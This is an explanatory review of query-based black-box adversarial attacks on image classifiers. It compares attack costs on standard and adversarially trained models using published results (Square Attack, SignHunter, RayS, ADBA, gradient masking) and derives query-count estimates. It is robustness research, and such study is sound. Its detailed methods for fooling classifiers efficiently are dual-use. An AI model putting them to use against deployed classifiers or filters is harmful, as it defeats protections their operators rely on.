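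When attacks were confined to one frequency at a time, high-frequency attacks worked best against standard models on CIFAR-10, and low-frequency attacks worked best against adversarially trained ones. On the other two datasets, both kinds of model were vulnerable to similar frequencies, but the adversarially trained models were more robust at every frequency.

Contrary to a common claim, adversarial training doesn't always move a model from high to low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues attribute the variation to the data. When they trained models with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed, accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 but about 35 on ImageNet. Evidently, a CIFAR-10 classifier can rely on fine detail, while an ImageNet classifier needs the broad shapes.

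The gradient spectra themselves are pictures with adjusted contrast, which makes weak frequencies easier to see, so they don't give the share of the gradient in each band. For that, the distance to the decision boundary is more informative. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, looked for the shortest Euclidean perturbation that changes the prediction while staying within a given band. (They call its length the margin, although it is a distance in pixel space and not a difference in scores.)

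If the model is locally linear, that distance is m/(ρ‖g‖), where ρ is the captured fraction for the band. Comparing two bands on the same image cancels both m and ‖g‖:

distance in high band / distance in low band = ρ in low band / ρ in high band

The comparison therefore shows how the gradient divides between bands, regardless of the overall distance to the boundary. It can be sensitive. In a toy dataset with 100 dimensions and one informative direction, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it.

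Standard MNIST and ImageNet networks had short distances at low frequencies and long ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. Adversarial training increased the distances in every band on all three datasets, with the largest increases at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, where the distances were roughly equal before adversarial training, this means the gradient moved towards low frequencies, in agreement with Maiya and colleagues. The MNIST and ImageNet results are less conclusive. If training tripled distances of 1 and 10 to 3 and 30, the distance in the high band would increase far more, but the gradient would be divided between the bands exactly as before.

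The pattern comes from the data as well as the architecture. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, the distances on MNIST and ImageNet largely swapped too. When they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, the network became insensitive to them, and its accuracy on the original test images dropped by only about 3%.

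It is harder to see why adversarial training has its greatest effect at high frequencies, since the perturbations made while training a CIFAR-10 network this way had nearly all their energy at low frequencies. The researchers propose that moving the training images slightly can make a network stop using one feature and use another instead. They tested this on a toy dataset with two informative directions. When the feature along the first direction was smaller than 0.2, the network made almost no use of it and used the second. Above 0.5, the network abruptly switched to using only the first. If adversarial training does the same thing, it may replace one set of shared directions with another, so an attacker's old search space could fail even if an equally small new one exists.

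A shift to low frequencies only loosely limits how many dimensions the gradients can span. Keeping the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction of a CIFAR-10 image leaves 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 dimensions. Within those, the gradients of different images could all share one direction or have none in common. A standard model's gradients could also have a stacked rank of one, if they had the same high-frequency pattern on every image.

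### The missing comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Nobody appears to have published the spectrum of stacked input gradients for a matched pair of standard and adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The measurement would take little compute, since it needs only two networks with the same architecture and training images, and one gradient of the score difference for each of a few thousand test images. The researcher would have to find the leading directions on one set of images and measure ρ on another, because directions chosen to fit one set of gradients fit new gradients less well.

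The result should include the whole spectrum, because "lower or higher rank" may have no single answer. Suppose that half of a standard model's squared gradient length lies along one shared direction and the rest is spread evenly over 3,000 others, while an adversarially trained model's gradients are spread evenly over 192 low-frequency directions. These numbers are invented, but they would fit both the loss of a few dominant directions that Gupta and colleagues reported and the concentration in a larger fixed subspace that Bell found:

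| | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 4 | 192 |
| Mean ρ² with the best 5 directions | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Mean ρ² with the best 192 directions | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Directions needed for a mean ρ² of 0.9 | 2,401 | 173 |

The adversarially trained model's gradients have a far higher effective rank than the standard model's, as measured by participation ratio, yet far fewer directions are needed to capture 90% of their squared length. An attacker searching the best five directions would capture much less of the gradient on the adversarially trained model than on the standard one, but searching the best 192 would capture nearly twice as much.

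## What determines how many queries an attack needs?

An attacker who searches a subspace can recover at most a fraction ρ of the gradient's length. Whether that is enough to change the prediction depends on how closely the perturbation must follow the gradient. Together, these two quantities give a rough query count.

### The required alignment

Let f again be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, with value m and gradient g at the original image. In a locally linear model, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε changes f by ε‖g‖ times the cosine between the perturbation and g. The attacker wants f to fall, so the perturbation should point against g. The prediction changes once the fall reaches m, so the size of the cosine has to be at least

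α = m/(ε‖g‖)

The required alignment α is the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary, m/‖g‖, divided by the budget. If α is above 1, no adversarial example exists within the budget, so no number of queries will find one. In the three-pixel example, the boundary is 0.08 away, so α is 0.8 for a budget of 0.1 and 0.2 for a budget of 0.4.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derived the distance to a linear boundary for a whole family of norms. For the maximum norm it is m/‖g‖₁, so

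α = m/(ε‖g‖₁)

The largest possible fall in f is ε‖g‖₁, and α is the fraction of that fall the attacker has to achieve. If all gradient entries have the same size, the attacker has to get a fraction (1 + α)/2 of their signs right, which is 52.5% when α is 0.05 and 85% when α is 0.7.

The CIFAR-10 results of Aggarwal and colleagues give a rough idea of real values. Going by the accuracy of their network trained at 8/255 under attacks at 4/255 and 8/255, an attacker with the larger budget faced an α above 1 on about 54% of the images that the network classified correctly, between 0.5 and 1 on 31%, and below 0.5 on 15%. For the standard network, α was below 0.5 on practically every image, because an attack with half the budget already succeeded. (These figures assume that PGD missed few adversarial examples.)

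### How alignment grows with queries

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, proved how good a gradient estimate an attacker can expect from a given number of queries. Their attack sees only labels, so it works from a point on the decision boundary, where a small step in any direction shows whether the score difference rises or falls. The attacker tries B directions of length 1, all perpendicular to each other and drawn at random from an n-dimensional subspace. The estimate is the average of these directions, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the label. As the steps become very small,

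expected cosine between estimate and gradient = cₙ ρ √(B/n)

where cₙ is a constant between 2/π and 1. The proof is short:

1. Suppose first that the subspace contains the whole gradient, so that ρ = 1. Let aᵢ be the cosine between the gradient and the i-th direction. The label gives the sign of aᵢ.
2. The sum of the signed directions has length √B, because it adds up B perpendicular vectors of length 1. Its cosine with the gradient is (|a₁| + … + |a_B|)/√B.
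3. Every |aᵢ| has the same average, so the expected cosine is √B times that average. For a random direction in n dimensions the average is cₙ/√n, or about 0.8/√n when n is large.
4. If the subspace contains only part of the gradient, the estimate can align only with that part, which multiplies the cosine by ρ.

With longer steps, curvature can make some labels misleading, and the theorem then gives a range instead of a single value.

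An attacker who sees scores can do slightly better by multiplying each direction by its measured slope. The sum of these scaled directions is the projection of g onto the B directions. Its squared cosine with g averages exactly ρ²B/n, so the cosine is about ρ√(B/n). An attacker who sees only labels needs about 1.6 times as many probes to reach the same cosine, plus the queries needed to find the boundary.

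In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues showed that when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, this projection, the least-squares solution, has the smallest error of any estimate that fits the measured slopes. To do better, the attacker needs prior knowledge, such as a subspace with a high ρ for its size.

Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 100 label queries on an ImageNet model with 150,528 pixel values. Searching the whole space gives an expected cosine of about 0.02. They found subspaces with a sixteenth of the dimensions and a ρ of 0.5, for which they report a cosine of about 0.06, although their formula gives 0.04. Without the subspace, doubling the cosine would take four times as many queries. A random subspace of the same size would not raise the cosine, because its ρ would be only about 0.25.

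### A cost estimate

An attack on a locally linear model succeeds once the cosine reaches α. Setting ρ√(B/n) equal to α and solving for B gives

B ≈ nα²/ρ², as long as α is no greater than ρ

The condition is needed because an n-dimensional subspace has only n mutually perpendicular directions. After trying all of them, the attacker knows the full projection of g onto the subspace, and the cosine between that projection and g is ρ. If α is greater than ρ, no number of queries in that subspace is enough. The formula is an estimate that combines the theorem with the definition of α, not a published result.

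Consider two invented CIFAR-10 models, with d = 3,072. The boundary of the first is at a twentieth of the budget, so α = 0.05. The boundary of the second is at 70% of the budget, so α = 0.7. The table shows the estimated number of queries in four search spaces:

| Search space | α = 0.05 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 dimensions | 7.7 | 1,505 |
| 300 dimensions, ρ = 0.8 | 1.2 | 230 |
| 300 dimensions, ρ = 0.6 | 2.1 | fails |
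| 300 random dimensions, ρ ≈ 0.31 | 7.7 | fails |

In the full space, the number of queries rises from about 8 to about 1,505, even though the gradients of different images are arranged as before. The number of queries grows with the square of α, so a boundary 14 times as far away takes 14², or 196, times as many.

Using the subspace with ρ = 0.8 cuts the number of queries needed to attack each model by a factor of about 6.6. This factor is ρ²d/n, which doesn't depend on α. But the attack on the second model fails if ρ falls below 0.7, while the attack on the first model needs a ρ of only 0.05.

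If searching the subspace isn't enough, the attacker can search the remaining dimensions. With ρ = 0.6, the 300 shared directions contain 0.36 of the gradient's squared length, and the attack needs 0.49. The other 2,772 dimensions contain the remaining 0.64, so getting the missing 0.13 from them takes about 563 more queries. The total is about 863, still well below the 1,505 needed without the subspace.

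The attacker can also ignore the subspace, which limits how much protection a model gains from breaking up shared directions. In this example, an attacker who lost the subspace with ρ = 0.8 entirely would need 6.6 times as many queries. The limit can be much higher if the gradients share more structure. If a single known direction held half of every gradient's squared length, ρ would be 0.71, and one query to find the direction's sign would be enough even for the second model. Without that direction, the attacker would need 1,505 queries.

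### How far to trust the estimate

The formula counts only the probes, but the attacker also needs one query for the original score and one to check the final image. The formula is also based on averages, so about half of all attempts at α = 0.05 would need more than eight probes. At α = 0.7, the random variations largely cancel out.

Using perpendicular directions matters more when α is large. An attacker who averages independent random directions, as in the basic estimator, needs about dα²/(1 − α²) queries, which is still about 8 for the first model but about 2,950 for the second. Using the least-squares estimate instead of averaging brings the second figure back to about 1,505.

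The formula's strongest assumption is that the model is linear across the whole perturbation budget. A real attack takes several steps and re-estimates the gradient between them, which requires extra queries but can also exploit curvature. Adversarially trained models have lower curvature, so the formula should describe them better than it describes standard ones. The formula also ignores the limits on pixel values, which can cut off part of a perturbation.

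Godfrey and colleagues tested the linear account of subspaces on standard models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran PGD, letting it change only a random subset of n pixel values. Under the linear model, the distance to the boundary should grow as √(d/n) in the Euclidean norm and as d/n in the maximum norm, so the success rate should depend only on ε√(n/d) or εn/d. When they plotted the success rate against these quantities, the curves for different values of n almost coincided. On a ResNet-50 and 10,000 ImageNet images, success dropped substantially only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the pixel values. These results support the condition on α and ρ, but PGD had the true gradient, so the experiment doesn't test the number of queries.

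### Attacks that look only for signs

Under the maximum norm, the best perturbation depends only on the signs of the gradient. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) therefore introduces SignHunter, an attack that never estimates the gradient's magnitude. It gives every pixel value a sign and changes the value by ε in that direction. It then flips all the signs at once, followed by each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps a flip only if the loss rises. After about 2d queries, it has tested every sign separately and, if the loss is close to linear, does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method.

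Any method would need many queries to find the sign of every gradient component. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly cite a lower bound of d/log₂(d + 1) queries for d input dimensions, even if each query revealed how many signs were wrong. For Inception v3, that is about 14,900 queries. Successful attacks therefore have to stop long before finding all the signs.

The number of queries follows the same square law when the attacker stops early. Suppose the gradient's entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the attacker has found the best sign for each of N equal blocks of d/N entries. The entries' effects partly cancel within a block, so the block's total effect grows only as the square root of its size. Adding up the blocks gives a share √(N/d) of the largest possible fall in f, so reaching a share α takes N ≈ dα² blocks. SignHunter uses about twice as many queries, because it tries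 the larger blocks first. If neighbouring entries share a sign, they don't cancel within a block, so the attack needs fewer queries.

### How many signs are enough?

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly extended the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues gave an attack only some of the correct gradient signs. They used 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with standard models and maximum-norm budgets of 0.3, 12/255 and 0.05. For each image, they set a chosen percentage of the signs correctly and the rest at random, then took a single step. With the correct signs for the largest 30% of gradient entries, the models misclassified about 70% of the images they had previously classified correctly.

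This shows that α was well below 1 on most images, but the result is less impressive than it sounds. Wrong and right guesses among the random signs nearly cancel, so the perturbation achieves roughly the share of ‖g‖₁ that lies in the chosen entries. The largest 30% of entries hold 30% of ‖g‖₁ if all entries have the same size, and about 58% if they follow a normal distribution. A black-box attacker also doesn't know which entries are largest.

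Ilyas and colleagues' original result is more informative, because a random 20% of the entries contains about 20% of ‖g‖₁ whatever the distribution. By the same reasoning, α was no more than about 0.2 on the 60% or more of images where their attack succeeded.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated their experiment with Euclidean budgets of 3 on MNIST and 127 on CIFAR-10 (on a brightness scale of 0 to 255). Spread evenly over the image, these budgets let each pixel value change only about a third as much on MNIST, and a fifth as much on CIFAR-10, as the maximum-norm budgets did. The misclassification rates fell sharply, as expected when α becomes three to five times as large.

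Both teams ran the experiment only on standard models. The linear estimate predicts a very different result for the adversarially trained network of Aggarwal and colleagues. At a budget of 8/255, correct signs for a random half of the entries should fool the network on only about 15% of the images it classifies correctly.

### Counting adversarial directions

Another way to measure α is to count the perpendicular perturbations that each change the prediction on their own. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can have a cosine of α or more with a given gradient. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between a vector and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. So if k directions each have a squared cosine of at least α², kα² can't exceed 1.

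The limit can be reached when 1/α² is a whole number no larger than d. In four dimensions, for example, a gradient along (1, 1, 1, 1) has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the four axes. In general, one can rotate k axes until the gradient has a cosine of 1/√k with each.

For a loss that has to rise by γ, α = γ/(ε‖g‖). At α = 0.05 there can be 400 adversarial directions, but at α = 0.7 there can be only two. The paper prints this ratio upside down and repeats the error in its verbal summary, where the number of directions grows with the required rise in the loss instead of shrinking.

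Combining the limit k ≈ 1/α² with the cost in the full space, B ≈ dα², gives

B ≈ d/k

A model with many adversarial directions around an image therefore takes few queries to attack. But the number of directions depends only on α, so a lower number after adversarial training would not mean that the training had broken up a shared subspace.

Tramèr and colleagues built such sets of directions for MNIST networks with a Euclidean budget of 5. They found an average of 44.28 successful directions per image for a fully connected network and 15.18 for a convolutional one. The most vulnerable images had over 200 on the fully connected network. If all images were alike, these averages would correspond to α values of 0.15 and 0.26, or about 18 and 52 queries. Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the full budget, also fooled the two networks in 99% and 80% of cases, so the directions belong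 to large connected regions of adversarial examples.

### Counts on ImageNet models

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to the maximum norm. Each direction changes every pixel value by ε. In a set of four directions, each matches three quarters of the gradient's signs and achieves half of the largest possible rise in the loss, while in a set of 100, each matches 55% of the signs and achieves a tenth of that rise.

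They tested three Inception v3 models on 500 correctly classified images, looking for up to 100 directions per image at budgets of 4, 10 and 16 on a scale of 256 brightness levels:

- The standard model had more than 50 adversarial directions on 30% of the images.
- The second model had trained on one-step adversarial examples. At budgets of 10 and above, the search found no directions at all on about 80% of the images, but at least 90 on most of the others.
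- The third model had undergone ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from other networks whose weights stay fixed. Only a small fraction of images had many adversarial directions.

For the standard model, 50 directions correspond to an α of 0.14 and about 5,400 queries in the full space. By this estimate, 70% of the images should take at least that many. But Square Attack needed a median of only 24 queries on a standard Inception v3, at a slightly smaller budget. Part of the difference probably comes from curvature, because a search that follows only the gradient at the original image misses adversarial directions that appear further away. The rest must come from structure that lets an attacker do better than random probing, such as neighbouring pixels with similar gradients. Standard ImageNet models may therefore have a lot of this structure for adversarial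 training to remove.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking mostly explains why the second model appears strongly robust on four images out of five. One-step training had made the loss more curved near the images instead of making the network robust, as in the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw.

Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of this:

- On the standard model, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an attack with many steps reached. On the one-step-trained model it reached only 7%.
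- The cosine similarity between the perturbations from the two attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02.
- The average gradient was longer than in the standard model, at 0.17 against 0.10. A flat loss therefore can't explain why the attack failed.

The model misclassified 22.0% of images without any attack and 26.6% under a one-step attack that used its own gradient. One-step perturbations made on a different network, Inception v4, raised the error rate to 36.3%. An attack that used half the allowed perturbation on a random step before computing the gradient raised it to 64.8%. Using the gradient for both steps gave 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one based on the gradient at the original image.

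Masking makes α misleading if one computes it from the gradient at the original image. The formula uses the average slope of the score across the whole budget, which can differ greatly from that gradient if the score bends sharply close to the image. Query attacks are less sensitive to such bends when they use long probes. SignHunter's probes always use the whole budget, so they extend past these bends.

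Ensemble adversarial training reduced the masking but may not have removed it. For the third model, the one-step attack produced 13% of the loss that the stronger attack did, still less than the 19% for the standard model. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used SignHunter to attack a similar model, trained with one more fixed network. Tramèr and colleagues had tested that model with perturbations made on other networks and measured an error rate of at most 33.4%. SignHunter raised the error rate from 26.7% to 40.6% with 20 queries and to 90.8% with 1,000. Adversarial examples for this kind of model were therefore plentiful and fairly easy to find, even though a search along the gradient had found few.

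### Models trained with PGD

Nobody seems to have counted perpendicular adversarial directions at a fixed budget for models trained with PGD. In the closest work, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured distances instead, comparing standard and adversarially trained ResNets. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions.

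The boundary was further away and flatter in the adversarially trained networks. In both types of network, the distance rose quickly over the first few directions and then more slowly. The perturbations became noticeable at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and only after the 50th for the standard one. An attacker with a fixed budget would therefore have fewer directions to use against the adversarially trained network.

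These results don't translate directly into a value of k. Tramèr and colleagues divide the gradient equally among all their directions, while Paiton and colleagues use as much of it as possible on the first. In a perfectly linear model with ten classes, Paiton and colleagues' search would stop after nine directions, one for each wrong class. It found 50, so the later ones depended on curvature or on earlier directions that were not quite the shortest.

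Adversarial training also increased the variety of wrong classes near an image for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This could make an untargeted attack somewhat easier than the formula implies, because α depends only on the boundary with the runner-up class. If several other boundaries are almost as close, attackers can cross whichever one they find first.

The accuracy figures of Aggarwal and colleagues again allow a rough prediction for a fixed budget. For their network trained at 8/255, α was above 0.5 at that budget on about 85% of the correctly classified images, so these images should have at most three perpendicular adversarial directions. The 54% of images with α above 1 should have none. For the standard network, α was below 0.5 on nearly every image, so the linear estimate allows at least four directions and possibly hundreds.

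## How many more queries do attacks spend on adversarially trained models?

By the linear estimate, an attacker should need about 200 times as many queries when the decision boundary is 14 times as far away. Published averages differ greatly from this estimate. In several paired experiments, the mean number of queries is lower on the adversarially trained model than on the standard one, but the attack's success rate falls sharply.

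### Square Attack at a budget of 4/255

Djilani and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because both of their target models are ResNet-50s. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images under the maximum norm and allowed Square Attack 1,000 queries per image. Its success rate was 79.04% on the standard model and about 16% on the adversarially trained one. SignFlip, a label-only attack that shrinks an adversarial perturbation while randomly flipping a few of its signs, fooled the adversarially trained model on 4.29% of images. They don't report how many queries either attack used.

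The 79.04% figure, unlike the 16%, needs some caution. Djilani and colleagues present it in a summary as the standard model's rate at 4/255. Elsewhere they write that Square Attack reached 79%, apparently on the adversarially trained model, when they raised the budget to 16/255 and doubled the number of queries. Both could be true, but one figure may be misplaced.

They also ran AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack as one of its components. AutoAttack's success rate is roughly the share of images that have an adversarial example within the budget. The table shows success rates in per cent for seven adversarially trained models. The last column is Square Attack's rate divided by AutoAttack's.

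| Model | AutoAttack | SignFlip | Square Attack | Square Attack's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 4.60 | 20.58 | 41 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 4.29 | 16.05 | 37 |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.87 | 3.79 | 15.09 | 35 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 1.63 | 8.90 | 32 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 1.28 | 8.71 | 32 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 1.65 | 8.65 | 33 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 1.42 | 8.56 | 33 |

The first three models had ordinary adversarial training. The other four also had extensive pretraining and heavy data augmentation.

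Square Attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 16 of every 100 images. AutoAttack fooled it on another 28, so those images had adversarial examples that Square Attack failed to find in 1,000 queries. Neither attack fooled it on the remaining 56, most of which probably have no adversarial examples.

On a standard ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeds on every image at this budget. If the 79.04% is right, Square Attack succeeded on 79% of the vulnerable images (those on which AutoAttack succeeds) for the standard model and 37% for the adversarially trained one. At the 79% rate, it would have fooled the adversarially trained model on about 35% of all images. So of the 63 percentage points it lost, about 19 come from vulnerable images that took too many queries. The other 44 or so come from images on which AutoAttack also failed, and extra queries would not recover those because the images have no adversarial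 examples to find.

The same is true of the differences among the adversarially trained models. Square Attack's success rate falls by more than half from the top of the table to the bottom, but its share of AutoAttack's successes falls only from 41% to about 33%.

A third is a good share for 1,000 queries. By the linear estimate, an attacker who probes all 150,528 pixel values without knowing where to look would need an α below about 0.08 to succeed within 1,000 queries. Few of the vulnerable images on an adversarially trained model are likely to be that close to the boundary, so Square Attack's patches probably still help against such a model.

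### Label-only attacks, with query counts

For query counts as well as success rates, the best recent source is the January 2026 study of label-only attacks by Liu and colleagues. Three of the attacks they compare search for a pattern of signs, one for each pixel value:

- RayS starts by brightening every pixel equally and uses a binary search to find how far it has to go before the label changes. It then flips the signs in one half of the image, then the other half, then each quarter and so on. It keeps a flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction.
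- ADBA saves most of the binary searches by testing two candidate flips at the same distance. If only one of them still changes the label, that one wins. If both do, ADBA shrinks the distance until one fails.
- DPAttack, which is Liu and colleagues' own method, starts from a better guess. It draws a random blocky pattern whose frequencies match those of the image, then flips whole runs of equal signs in that pattern instead of cutting across them.

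They attacked 200 images per model with a limit of 1,000 queries. The standard models were a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05. The adversarially trained models were WideResNets, presumably attacked with the same budget. Means are over successful attacks only, and the DPAttack rows are for the version that chooses its block size for each image:

| Dataset and attack | Standard: success (%) | Standard: mean queries | Adversarially trained: success (%) | Adversarially trained: mean queries |
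|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, RayS | 89.5 | 312 | 44.5 | 189 |
| ImageNet, ADBA | 93.5 | 163 | 45.0 | 143 |
| ImageNet, DPAttack | 97.5 | 131 | 48.5 | 191 |
| CIFAR-10, RayS | 91.0 | 305 | 20.5 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10, ADBA | 98.0 | 205 | 20.0 | 211 |
| CIFAR-10, DPAttack | 98.5 | 161 | 21.0 | 205 |

With 200 images, a success rate near 45% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Chance could therefore easily explain the differences between attacks on the adversarially trained models, but not the differences between the two kinds of model.

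Adversarial training lowered the mean number of queries that RayS and ADBA needed to attack ImageNet models. The medians also fell, from 226 queries to 91 for RayS and from 97 to 58 for ADBA. HopSkipJump is an older attack that estimates the direction of the boundary from random probes. Its mean fell too, from 164 queries to 112, while its success rate dropped from 20.5% to 10.5%.

(These success rates are far above SignFlip's 4% or so, but a budget of 0.05 is more than three times 4/255.)

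### Why the mean can fall when attacks get harder

Failures take the most expensive images out of the mean. Suppose that five images need 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 queries on a standard model and exactly four times as many on an adversarially trained one. With a limit of 1,000 queries:

| | Standard | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | |
| Mean over successes | 310 | 467 | 1.5 |
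| Mean with failures counted as 1,000 | 310 | 680 | 2.2 |
| Mean over the easiest three images | 117 | 467 | 4 |
| Median over all five images | 200 | 800 | 4 |

A fourfold increase in queries appears as only a 1.5-fold increase in the mean over successes. That mean would even fall if the easy images stayed easy and the rest became impossible to attack. For example, if the first two images took 60 and 120 queries on the adversarially trained model and the other three had no adversarial example, the mean over successes would be 90.

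A simple correction is to charge every failure at the full limit, since the attacker did spend those queries. For ADBA on ImageNet:

- Standard: 0.935 × 163 + 0.065 × 1,000 ≈ 217 queries per image
- Adversarially trained: 0.45 × 143 + 0.55 × 1,000 ≈ 614 queries per image

The ratio changes from 0.88 to 2.8. The other pairs change in the same direction:

| Dataset and attack | Ratio of means over successes | Standard, failures charged | Adversarially trained, failures charged | Ratio |
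|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, RayS | 0.61 | 384 | 639 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, ADBA | 0.88 | 217 | 614 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, DPAttack | 1.46 | 153 | 608 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, RayS | 0.95 | 368 | 854 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ADBA | 1.03 | 221 | 842 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DPAttack | 1.27 | 174 | 833 | 4.8 |

These ratios are an improvement, but they depend heavily on the chosen query limit. On the standard ResNet-50, ADBA fooled all 200 images with a limit of 5,000 queries, using a mean of 249. If it never fooled the remaining images on the adversarially trained model, the mean there, counting each failure as the full limit, would be about 2,800 queries with a limit of 5,000 and about 5,600 with a limit of 10,000. The ratio would rise from 2.8 to 11 and then to 22, even though the attack and both models stayed the same.

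### Comparing equal shares of the images

The example with five images suggests two more reliable measures. One is the median number of queries over all images, counting each failure as more than the query limit. ADBA fooled the standard ImageNet model on 49.5% of images within 100 queries, so its median was about 100. It fooled the adversarially trained model on 45% within 1,000, so its median there was above 1,000, at least ten times as high. The same reasoning gives a factor of at least five for RayS and at least twenty for DPAttack.

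The other measure compares the easiest images on one model with an equal share of the easiest images on the other. This is possible because Liu and colleagues ran the attacks on standard models with many different limits. For each attack, the table uses the lowest limit at which the success rate on the standard model was at least about as high as on the adversarially trained one:

| Dataset and attack | Standard | Adversarially trained, limit 1,000 | Ratio of means |
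|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, RayS | 51.0% within 200, mean 109 | 44.5%, mean 189 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, ADBA | 49.5% within 100, mean 56 | 45.0%, mean 143 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, DPAttack | 55.0% within 50, mean 23 | 48.5%, mean 191 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, RayS | 26.5% within 150, mean 93 | 20.5%, mean 290 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ADBA | 24.5% within 80, mean 47 | 20.0%, mean 211 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, DPAttack | 30.0% within 50, mean 24 | 21.0%, mean 205 | 8.5 |

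All the ratios are now above one, but they are still much smaller than a square law would suggest if the boundary were ten times as far away. There are at least two reasons. First, these are the easiest images, and some images are quite close to the boundary even on an adversarially trained model. Second, label-only attacks have fixed overhead. Liu and colleagues report that an ordinary binary search along one direction takes about 20 queries, and that DPAttack uses about 15 queries on a standard model, or 25 on an adversarially trained one, just to choose its block size. When an attack on a standard model takes only 23 queries, most of them are overhead, so a tenfold increase in the queries needed for the actual search would raise the total by a much smaller factor.

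DPAttack has the highest ratios because its starting pattern is so effective on standard models that the attack often has little left to search for, whereas on adversarially trained models it usually has to search.

### Early results with higher limits

With a limit of 1,000 queries, we can't tell whether the failed attacks would have succeeded with more. Two papers from 2019 help answer this because they compare query attacks with white-box attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group.

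Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, used an attack that shifts every pixel value by plus or minus ε and searches over the signs. It succeeded on about 48% of images, with a mean of 1,261 queries. This success rate is close to the 47.2% achieved by PGD, a white-box attack.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly reported that SignHunter reduced the model's accuracy to 47.16%, with a mean of 569 queries per success, while the best white-box attack had reduced it to 44.71%. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, so SignHunter found about 94% as many adversarial examples as the best white-box attack.

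A mean of 1,261 queries over successful attacks requires a query limit well above 1,000. Query attacks therefore seem to succeed eventually on nearly every image that can be attacked on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and it appears that no attack can succeed on the other half of the images within the budget. This may not hold on ImageNet, where images have about fifty times as many pixel values to search. Square Attack's share of 37% on the ResNet-50 could reflect the low query limit, the larger images or both.

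Javeri and colleagues ran SignHunter on a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a limit of 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 98.97% of images with a mean of 230 queries, so the 569 queries for the adversarially trained model are about 2.5 times as many. This ratio is not a fair comparison, because the perturbation budgets differed. Javeri and colleagues used 12.75 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used 12 in their own tests on standard CIFAR-10 models, but the attack on the adversarially trained model used only 8. The larger budget makes the standard model look easier to attack than it would at 8, which inflates the ratio. The 569 figure has the opposite effect because it leaves out more than half of the images.

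### The architecture matters too

Most of these pairs differ in more than their training. Liu and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a WideResNet on ImageNet, and a VGG-16 with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Their own results contain a warning about this. They also attacked a large CLIP model, which labels a picture by comparing it with text descriptions, on photographs from a dataset called ObjectNet. This model had no adversarial training, and the budget was again 0.05. The ADBA results were:

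| Query limit | Success (%) | Mean queries over successes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49.5 | 156 |
| 1,000 | 61.0 | 257 |
| 3,000 | 82.5 | 636 |
| 15,000 | 95.5 | 1,527 |
| 40,000 | 99.5 | 2,426 |

For about half of the images, ADBA's mean was 156 queries on the CLIP model and 143 on the adversarially trained WideResNet. With failures charged at 1,000, the figures are 547 and 614. A standard model can therefore cost nearly as much to attack as an adversarially trained one, at least when it is much larger, takes bigger images and faces different photographs. (The table also shows how far the mean over successes depends on the limit. It grew more than ninefold between 1,000 and 40,000 queries.)

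Attacks on the CLIP model did eventually succeed. With a limit of 1,000 queries, an image that needs 2,000 counts as the same failure as an image with no adversarial example, so it is hard to tell a model that takes many queries to attack from a robust one.

In a larger comparison, *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 29 query attacks on nine standard and five adversarially trained models across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Among the standard models, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which they attributed to smoother decision boundaries. This seems to conflict with the argument that smoothness helps a score-based attacker, but smoother boundaries also tend to be farther from the inputs, and that distance could explain the resistance.

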